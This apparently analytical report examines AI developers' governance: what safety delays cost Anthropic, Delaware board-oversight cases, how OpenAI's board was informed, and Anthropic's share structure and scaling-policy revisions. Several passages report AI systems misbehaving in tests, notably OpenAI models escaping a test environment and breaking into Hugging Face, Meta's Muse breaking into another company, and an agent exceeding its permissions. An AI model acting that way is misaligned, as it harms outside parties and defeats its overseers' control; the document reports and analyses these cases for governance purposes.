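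Anthropic owes these bills even if the model is on time, so they should not be added to the lost revenue. A year's commitments of $70.7 billion come to about $17.7 billion a quarter, and including that sum would make a three-month delay look like a $21 billion decision. The contracts matter because they keep costs from falling when revenue does. The third quarter was a mild example. Revenue grew by nearly half, but computing costs rose from 48 to 58 percent of revenue, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million.

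Postponing a training run can also free chips for paying customers almost at once, which may offset a good part of the cost of the delay to January. Anthropic says customers want more computing than it can supply. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent at most 27 percent of its computing budget on serving customers, and at least 66 percent on training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides chips between training and customers, so outsiders can't calculate the offset. Holding back a finished model frees fewer chips, because its training is already done.

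### Customers, lenders and the share price

Usage-based sales made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. These customers can send half their work to another model without cancelling anything. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the hardware company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). He was talking about price, but a late model also gives customers a reason to try a rival. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers only in April, according to data from the payments company Ramp. Outsiders can track such counts monthly, but they can't tell whether customers left over a delay or over price.

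Slow revenue can also make Anthropic's borrowing more expensive. Broadcom has agreed to take up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, as payment for chip rent. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Missing the contract's revenue conditions triggers the higher rate, and Broadcom may then convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price (UA.News, 2026, *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*). If Anthropic issued every note at the higher rate, the extra interest would start at about $1.7 billion a year, but a single bad quarter would affect only the notes issued in it. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Those targets are blacked out in the published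 contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether a three-month delay would trigger either penalty.

A lower share price could be the largest cost and is the hardest to estimate. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, investors cut their year-end forecasts to about $74 billion, presumably of run-rate revenue, since booked revenue could hardly be that high. Some began to consider a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, which Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), citing Reuters, described as a reduction. Anthropic then passed $74 billion in October. Estimates that change this much within weeks are a poor measure of what one delay costs.

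A lower valuation costs the company money only when it sells shares, and Anthropic has just sold 956 million at $83 each (NDTV Profit, 2026), raising about $79.4 billion before fees. A price 10 percent lower would have cost it $7.9 billion, twice the lost revenue in the worked example. Investors don't seem to have imposed such a penalty. The prospectus had disclosed the training delay more than three weeks earlier, and the final price was still above Anthropic's proposed range of $70 to $78. The price might have been even higher without the delay, but there is no way to observe that.

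### Paying for a pause in advance

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, proposes that boards work out these costs before approving a launch. The chief financial officer would model a 90-day delay to show which computing bills continue, what the company owes customers, and what happens to cash, pay and the forecasts it has given investors. Sharma, who works on international AI standards, describes the 90 days as a stress test, not a recommended length for every delay. The test would show whether using a safeguard would cause a financial crisis. If so, the board can raise more cash or promise customers less while it still has time.

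Outsiders can run part of this test on Anthropic. Nearly all of its computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay. Even the SpaceX contract would keep running, because notice given on the first day would take effect only as the delay ended. Anthropic could cover these bills. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice its computing commitments for the following year, and the share sale has added to that. The company would have to disclose what it has promised customers and how much a missed target would cut executives' pay.

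Delays will become harder to afford. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, or about $26 billion for each quarter of delay. Anthropic can pay that comfortably if its revenue keeps growing, but a quarter's delay could be a serious strain if growth stalls.

One risk of Sharma's proposal is that managers could use the figure to argue against delaying. The finance chief would bring a cost in dollars, while the safety team could usually offer only a judgement about a harm that might never happen. It still seems better for directors to see the cost before launch day than to hear it first from someone who wants to ship.

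In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It also pledged to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies, explains that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A pause is costly, so managers who want to avoid one have to get the safeguards ready in time. The financial pledge matters because managers whose company can't survive a pause will look for reasons not to call one.

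Anthropic has since dropped the unconditional commitment that the money was meant to support. In the July 2026 version of the policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, not "hard commitments". Without a fixed point at which it must pause, Anthropic has no particular pause to save for, though its finance staff may still be planning for one. Observer and Tom's Hardware both examined the spending commitments closely, and neither mentions money set aside for a pause.

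### Spending on safety work

The draft prospectus that Wang and Soni reviewed gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds among computing, expensive staff and safety. In September the company separately disclosed that safety work had used about 6 percent of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July.

Anthropic spent at least an estimated $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Six percent of that is about $360 million, or $180 million a quarter. This is a rough estimate because it assumes that the sample week was typical and that "AI research" covers the same computing as Tom's Hardware's category, which is probably too broad. It also leaves out salaries. Even if the true figure were several times higher, it would be well below the $3.75 billion in the worked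 example, so the safety work itself probably costs much less than waiting for it to finish.

The 6 percent figure isn't enough to rank Anthropic against other developers. A comparable figure from OpenAI, Google or Meta would have to cover research computing over a stated period and define safety work the same way. Companies might disagree about whether training a model to follow instructions counts as safety or product development. Total computing plans are easier to compare. CNA compares Anthropic's $518 billion with Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project whose costs OpenAI expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX.

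### Whether restraint can pay for itself

Some people expect caution to earn money. Walter told Observer that responsible development is commercially valuable because companies using AI for important decisions need systems they can trust, and unsafe results can be costly for them. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but also conceded there that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

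Sales figures are consistent with the optimistic view. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on language models through programming interfaces. Menlo based the estimate partly on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February and restricted Mythos Preview in April, and its revenue then more than doubled, from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. These two costly decisions didn't stop the company from growing, but they may not have helped it either. Customers could have come because Claude was good at writing code. Better evidence would be a survey asking buyers why they chose a supplier, or a comparison of how long customers stayed after a developer held something back.

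Restraint may also avoid the losses that incidents cause. Preventing the Hugging Face break-in would have spared OpenAI at least the training pause it announced in August. Stronger safeguards on Fable might also have prevented the June government order, which followed a report that someone had bypassed the existing ones. But the order came even though Anthropic had already spent months preparing safeguards for models of this class.

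## What a board needs to be told

A finance chief can estimate what a delay will cost, but directors can weigh that cost against the danger only if someone tells them what the safety tests found. Here, an informed board is one that learns of a safety finding early enough, and in enough detail, to change the decision. If the board first hears of a finding the day before launch, when customers have already signed contracts, it is too late. An update a month ahead that testing is "on track, with some open items" comes early enough but doesn't give directors enough detail to act on.

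Managers can inform directors of a decision, consult them about it, or ask them to approve it. Suppose tests show that a new agent exceeds its permissions in one run out of fifty. Managers who inform the board report that result and their plan to release the agent anyway. Directors who dislike the plan then have to overrule the chief executive, a drastic step. Managers who consult the board ask for its view while they are still choosing between release and delay, but managers make the final choice. If the company's rules require board approval, managers can't release the agent until the directors vote to allow it.

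A vote gives directors little control if they lack accurate information. If managers wrongly tell directors that safety reviewers have cleared a release, and the directors approve it for that reason, they have less real control than directors who have no vote but know the release wasn't cleared. According to one account, OpenAI's directors came close to approving a release this way in 2022.

### Four Delaware cases

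The duty of oversight under Delaware law requires directors to set up a system that reports the company's central risks to them, and to respond when it reports trouble. Four cases explain most of this duty. In each, shareholders sued on the company's behalf, so any money they won would have gone to the company.

Caremark was a health care company whose employees allegedly broke federal and state law. It paid roughly $250 million in civil and criminal penalties, according to Quimbee's *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, and shareholders then sued the directors for failing to supervise the staff. In the settlement, the directors paid nothing and the board promised more cautious policies, including a compliance and ethics committee. Allen (1996), the judge who reviewed the settlement, wrote in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* that directors have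 a duty to try in good faith to make sure that the company has an adequate system for getting information to them.

Allen also made the duty hard to enforce. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2009), shareholders had to show that directors knew or should have known of legal violations and made no good-faith effort to prevent or remedy them. He called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment.

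*Marchand v. Barnhill* gave the duty more force. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with the bacterium listeria, and three people died. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the reports supposedly never reached the board. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a shareholder inspected the company's records and alleged that the board minutes for that year never mentioned them. A lower court dismissed the suit, but Delaware's Supreme Court revived it. Strine (2019) pointed out that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Managers had passed on some favourable news but left out the reports that contradicted it.

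The company argued that it followed food safety rules and had manuals for its staff. That didn't satisfy the court, which was looking for a board-level system. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the resulting test as whether directors monitor issues that are "mission critical" to the business. The decision let the claims proceed but did not find the directors liable.

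Two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max airliner led to *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), in which the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss most of the shareholders' case. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court accepted that shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no way of overseeing safety before the first crash, in October 2018, and ignored warning signs between that crash and the second, in March 2019. The court also considered it reasonable to infer that helpful information missing from the documents Boeing produced "does not exist" (Weil, 2021). Directors who discussed safety at length but kept no record of it would therefore start such a case at a disadvantage.

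The McDonald's case concerned officers, the senior managers who run a company from day to day. Shareholders sued the company's directors and its former head of human resources, alleging that the company had tolerated sexual harassment. The former head of human resources argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight, but the judge disagreed in January 2023, as Cadwalader explains. The Delaware Court of Chancery reasoned, in part, in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) that a board gets relevant and timely information through its officers, so the system fails if officers have no duty to gather it and pass it on. The court still dismissed the suit five weeks later, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

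"Demand futility" is one of the main obstacles in these cases. The board normally decides whether to bring a claim that belongs to the company, so shareholders must first show why it can't decide fairly. They must also show bad faith, meaning that the defendants knowingly failed in their duty and weren't just careless. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments* finds that courts have become more receptive to such claims in recent years. Still, none of these four cases ended with a court finding a director liable after a trial.

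### An objection that never reaches the board

Suppose a developer's safety team tells managers that a model's safeguards are too weak, but the managers release the model on schedule and the directors never hear of the objection. The closest precedent is the Blue Bell case. For a company that sells little besides AI models, the safety of those models is about as central as food safety was to Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. If the developer had no regular way for serious objections to reach the board, and the model then caused a disaster, shareholders who sued the directors would have a reasonable chance of getting past a motion to dismiss.

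A developer with a safety framework and a board committee could answer that it does have a system. Shareholders would then have to argue that directors ignored a warning. Managers who keep the safety team's objection to themselves therefore strengthen the directors' defence, because the directors never received a warning to ignore. The McDonald's ruling partly closes this gap by letting shareholders sue the managers instead. But a manager who honestly believed the safety team was wrong would have a good answer to a charge of bad faith.

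The duty may not apply at all. Allen wrote about violations of law, and a manager who overrides a safety team may not be breaking any. Courts generally leave ordinary business risks to directors' judgement. California's SB 53 somewhat weakens this objection because it requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A release that violated the framework could therefore break the law.

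Safety staff who test a model for weeks will disagree with its builders many times, mostly about small things, and directors who received every dispute would probably miss the important one. Somebody has to filter the disputes, and the people who know enough to do it are often the managers whose decision is in dispute. One workable rule is to send the board any objection that would bar the release under the framework if it were correct, and any objection that the person who raised it still stands by after hearing management's reply. Managers could still explain why they disagree, but they couldn't decide alone to keep such an objection from the directors.

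### OpenAI's board, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI's board in this period governed a nonprofit that controlled the business. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could bring the usual kind of oversight suit on its behalf. Much of the public evidence about what the directors heard comes from their own accounts and from a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024. He accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case reached trial in Oakland in spring 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

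Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, said the company did not tell the board before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said in an interview that Fortune (2024) reported. She repeated the claim in a sworn video deposition played at the trial, adding that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

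OpenAI's managers may reasonably have thought that releasing ChatGPT was not a matter for the board. The company presented it as a research preview, it was built on a family of models that developers could already use, and few people expected it to become so popular. The managers are also not known to have kept any safety finding about ChatGPT from the directors. The episode is good evidence that the board was out of touch with the company's products, but weaker evidence that anyone hid a danger from it.

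Two other episodes from that winter are closer to cases of an uninformed board. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before OpenAI released the model. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, that the test began before the company's safety board had reviewed the model. The safety board was an internal panel that reviewed models before release, separate from the company's directors. Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal (2025) adds that Altman and Brockman didn't mention the missed review in a six-hour meeting with the directors. One director found out just after the meeting, when an employee stopped them in the hallway.

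Hagey also describes a meeting about three contested additions to GPT-4. Altman told the directors that the safety panel had approved all three. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. If this account is right, the directors knew about the formal safety process and asked about it, but got a wrong answer, which they discovered only because Toner checked. Toner has said more generally that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore couldn't tell how well those processes worked.

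A similar dispute arose among the executives. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety panel. When lawyers asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that raised what appears to be the same matter, about GPT-4 Turbo, and accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

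Sutskever later acknowledged under oath that the memo had weaknesses. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He hadn't spoken to the company lawyer whose advice was in dispute, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety panel. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati's testimony is stronger in this respect because she was describing what Altman told her, but it doesn't establish whether he lied or misunderstood his lawyers.

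The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever had been considering concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever changed sides and supported his return. The board reinstated Altman within days, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left it. Adam D'Angelo, the Quora chief executive who later joined the Safety and Security Committee, stayed.

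In December 2023, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that Altman's dismissal was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). In March 2024, OpenAI announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had also found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. The firm did not find that concerns about product safety had led to the dismissal, but it concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. In May 2024, Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

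Some of the conflict was about Toner, who had published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board, and McCauley testified that he had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted this too. But Sutskever, who was not an ally of Altman's that autumn, testified that he had also supported removing Toner at one point and thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also said the board had rushed Altman's dismissal because it was inexperienced.

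At the trial, Altman argued that a for-profit company had been the only way to fund safe AI. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to harm a competitor to his own company, xAI. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. The judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were about OpenAI's change from a charity to a business, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told his directors in 2022.

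Several people with different interests describe the same problem. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* quotes Murati's complaint that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". McCauley testified that he wasn't forthcoming enough for the company's unusual structure to work. These witnesses knew one another and shared material, so their accounts aren't fully independent. Even so, directors probably lacked information they needed about safety reviews. It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. Nobody has shown that better information would have led the board to stop a particular release.

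### When directors heard about the incidents of 2026

OpenAI had an early warning of its July break-in at Hugging Face. By 26 May its models had escaped their test environment and reached the open internet. An internal team noticed, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The company later accepted that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

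Two employees had also emailed top executives to warn about poor monitoring during tests, according to a New York Times report reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thinks the board should answer for what happened. Whether it should depends on what the directors knew, and the published accounts discussed here don't establish whether the warnings went higher than the executives or when the board learned of the break-in. Altman has been a director again since 2024, so he could have known well before the rest of the board.

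OpenAI's later dismissal of three safety employees may affect what directors hear in future. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company hasn't published its detailed reasons, so outsiders can't judge the dispute. The former employees say in a joint letter that their colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If that is true, the board has a problem whether or not the firings were justified, because directors learned of the India test in 2022 only when an employee stopped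 one of them in a hallway.

Anthropic's directors must have known about its own break-ins and its delayed training run by 26 October, when the company filed the prospectus that described both. Dario and Daniela Amodei, as managers, presumably knew much earlier. It is not known when the outside directors learned, which matters more than the filing date because a director who first learned of a delay while reviewing the prospectus could correct the wording but was too late to influence the original decision.

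Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board, so at least one director knew of the Muse delay by the time he mentioned it publicly in September. It isn't clear when the other directors learned of the delay, or of the August test in which Muse broke into another company. Google doesn't appear in the earlier table of fourteen cases, so there is no comparable incident or delay for which to check when its directors heard.

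### Why a delay is easier to hide than an accident

An accident usually leaves evidence outside the company. Hugging Face published an account of the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's staff traced it to the company's models only on 18 and 19 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Even if OpenAI's managers had wanted to hide the attack from their directors, they could not have done so for long.

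When a date moves, directors don't know why unless somebody tells them, and managers can nearly always offer an ordinary explanation, such as late chips. A manager might prefer that explanation for innocent reasons, such as not wanting to alarm the board over a problem that engineers expect to fix in a fortnight. Conversely, a manager who missed a deadline for ordinary reasons may tell the board "we wanted to be careful" because it sounds better.

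If managers override a safety finding and release the model on time, the directors have no changed date to ask about. Suppose a developer plans twenty releases over two years and its safety staff seriously object to six. Managers delay two of the six and release the other four on schedule. Five other releases are late because of chips or bugs. If the board asks about all seven late releases and gets honest answers, it learns about the two objections that managers acted on but not the four they overrode, where the directors might have wanted to step in.

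Directors who rely on the release calendar get a misleadingly good impression of how managers treat safety findings. They would do better to ask for the findings, whether or not the release date changed. They can also ask when the safeguards will be ready and when everything else will be, two dates that outsiders rarely see, and use them to work out how much of a delay safety caused.

### What a useful board paper would contain

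The failures at Blue Bell, Boeing and OpenAI suggest most of what a useful board paper would contain. It could be short, perhaps four or five pages, with the test reports attached for directors who want them.

| Item | What directors need to see | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finding | What staff tested, how often the failure occurred, and how sure they are | Vague assurances that testing is going well |
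| The rule | The part of the safety framework that applies, and whether the model meets it | A claim of approval that nobody has checked |
| Proof of review | The reviewers' signed conclusion, including any step they skipped | Altman's reported statement about the three GPT-4 additions |
| The objection | The strongest disagreement, in the words of the person who holds it | Managers softening a warning as they pass it up |
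| The options | Release, restrict, delay or stop, with the likely harm and cost of each | A paper that offers only the choice managers have already made |
| The dates | When safeguards and everything else will be ready, and when the decision becomes hard to reverse | A safety delay that looks like an ordinary one, or a briefing that comes too late |
| Earlier objections | Every serious objection since the last meeting that managers overrode, with their reasons | Risks that never moved a release date |

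The last row should appear even when there is nothing to report. If managers have to write "none" and sign it, they can't later say the subject didn't come up. An officer who signs a false "none" also has a much weaker claim to good faith.

OpenAI's situation in late May shows how little information such a paper would need. Directors could have learned from it that agents in a hacking test had reached the open internet, that the company had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, and that the agents had begun to find Hugging Face credentials. It would also have included the executives' reason for carrying on, which was the release date, and the two employees' warnings if they had sent them by then. Directors could then have let the tests continue, asked for better monitoring first, or stopped them until engineers closed the gap. The right facts are easy to pick out in hindsight, and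 the directors might have chosen to continue, but they would have made that choice themselves, about six weeks before the attack.

A written paper isn't enough if the chief executive controls what goes into it. Directors also need to be able to question safety staff without the staff's managers in the room, and to call outside evaluators directly. Toner's 2022 document request is a good model because she simply asked to see the approvals. A committee could do the same for one randomly chosen release each quarter with almost no effort.

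Some company lawyers will worry that detailed board papers give future plaintiffs something to quote. A document showing that directors knew of a danger and did nothing would hurt those directors. But the Boeing ruling makes it risky to keep no record too, since a court may conclude that an unrecorded discussion never took place. Directors who read the objection, questioned the person who made it and recorded why they still chose to release the model would be in a fairly strong legal position, even if they turned out to be wrong about it.

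## Who has the power to make a delay hold

Directors who learn of a safety finding in time still need the power to act on it. Where that power lies depends on who can stop a release, who must be told about the finding, who can overrule a request to stop, and who can remove the person who overrules it.

Whether a delay holds depends on who can block a release, who can replace that person, and who learns of a dispute in time to act. A safety officer who must sign off on every release has little power if the chief executive can appoint a new one the same day. Even a body that can remove the chief executive can do little about a particular launch if it learns of the dispute a month later.

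### Anthropic's five kinds of share

A share normally gives its owner both a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Anthropic divides these between five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
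| F | Founder LLC, which has the only share | No | 50.1 percent of the total on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

Founder LLC's members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four members can decide how to use the Class F share, since each has one vote. General matters include shareholders' proposals and the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The 50.1 percent stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells.

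The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6 percent of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express. Adding the special share brings the seven founders' combined vote to around 61 percent, so the other shareholders combined can't outvote them.

Class N shares keep Google, which competes with Anthropic, from voting its stake. They generally convert to Class A only when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. Class E may matter in a crisis, though it looks minor. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and adds that staff receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

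### The trust and the board

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and don't share in its profits. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust. Its other members include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October.

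*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trust would gain power over the board in stages, choosing one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust would also get advance notice of some important board decisions. The third appointment was due by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

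The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit explains. It would have to replace directors until the board was willing to do so. One seat in the trust's majority also needs additional approval, according to Sharma. If the trust has a majority of only one seat, whoever gives that approval could decide whether it controls the board.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board helps oversee the safety and security of models. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to The Standard (2026). The company's safety framework gives the committee no vote of its own on a release, so its influence depends on persuading managers or the other directors.

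Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of the usual rules. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, on the nominations and governance committee. Most directors are independent, but she has a say in choosing who supervises management.

If most of the founders leave, the Class F share lapses and the board splits into three groups of directors who each serve three-year terms. thezvi expects the trust to run the company after that, and describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' public careers fit that description. People who have run a central bank or a health charity may be very good at noticing when a chief executive is evasive, but they will need help to judge whether a test of a model's sabotage skills was sound.

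### What Anthropic's policy requires before a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines what the model could do for cyberattackers, and the company decides case by case whether to release, restrict or withhold it. Anthropic publishes its broader judgement about catastrophic risk in a Risk Report every three to six months.

Under the July 2026 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about a Risk Report and any resulting plans to develop or deploy models. Once they approve the report, they send it to the board and the trust, along with their decision and the internal criticisms. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, tests and safeguards, so it may notice problems early, but neither the board nor the trust normally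 has to agree to the decision.

The exception concerns marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other developers' models already make possible. For example, Anthropic might argue for going ahead with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon because a rival already sells an equally dangerous model. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so either can block it.

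Oddly, this rule requires a chief executive to get permission from the board and the trust if he admits that a model is dangerous but says it is no worse than a rival's. If he says the model is safe, he needs only the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement, even if the safety team disagrees. The approval also applies to the Risk Report rather than to each launch. When a significantly more capable model goes on sale between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of its risks, but the policy doesn't require the board and the trust to approve that analysis.

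The policy still requires a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model have contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are as good as theirs.

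In every other case, a delay is voluntary. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The postponement of the training run appears to be voluntary, since Amodei presented it as a decision to ask for a higher standard and cited no rule that required it.

Several of the policy's other provisions make it harder to hide a disagreement. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions, though until July all staff with regular clearance did. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on those reports. The trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sensible.

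### From a pause commitment to a conditional one

The first version of the policy, in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more freedom to decide what counted as adequate. Anthropic also reported some small failures that month, including a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months because Anthropic thought rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but the change also shows that a breach has little consequence when the company that breaks a rule can also rewrite it.

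In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. In March 2025 it dropped the general commitment to prepare tests for the next level in advance, and in May it released Claude Opus 4 under level-three safeguards. Obsolete objected that the company had abandoned a promise with little public notice. Anthropic replied that it had a rigorous process for changing the policy and that its published versions described the major changes. The May 2025 text also let Anthropic use interim measures if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, so by then the policy did not strictly require a pause.

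Version 3.0 removed the unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic described the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, fix what hadn't, and make its decisions more transparent. Its main reason was a collective action problem, since a developer that paused alone would leave less careful rivals to set the pace and would lose its own ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) repeats.

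Tech Trenches accepts the logic but compares the timing of the change with the company's valuation. The commitment was in place when investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion and was still in place at $183 billion. Anthropic removed it in the month it raised money at a $380 billion valuation. The article doesn't claim that one caused the other, and the dates can't show whether it did, because the competition Anthropic faced was rising along with its valuation.

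*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode cites the rewrite as one reason he questions what kind of company Anthropic is. Calvin also objects that Anthropic created a second, weaker framework for legal compliance, which has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei responded with his own list, which included the delay of Mythos and the clash with the Pentagon.

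*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, argues that the old commitment was never as firm as it looked. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organization GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

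Two of the largest developers already had clauses that could make their safety measures depend on what competitors did. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* said in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic therefore gave up a stricter position than its competitors held, which makes the change disappointing but also less likely to start a trend.

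The collective action argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. A two-year pause would probably end a leading developer's lead, while a six-week pause would only narrow it. Anthropic chose to accept that smaller loss nine months after the rewrite.

The process for changing the policy matters at least as much as its current text. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trust has the right to refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies on marginal risk, but the policy gives it no veto over a revision that would remove that right.

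### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The foundation's control comes from its right to appoint and remove the company's directors rather than from its stake, which was only about a quarter of the company when OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025.

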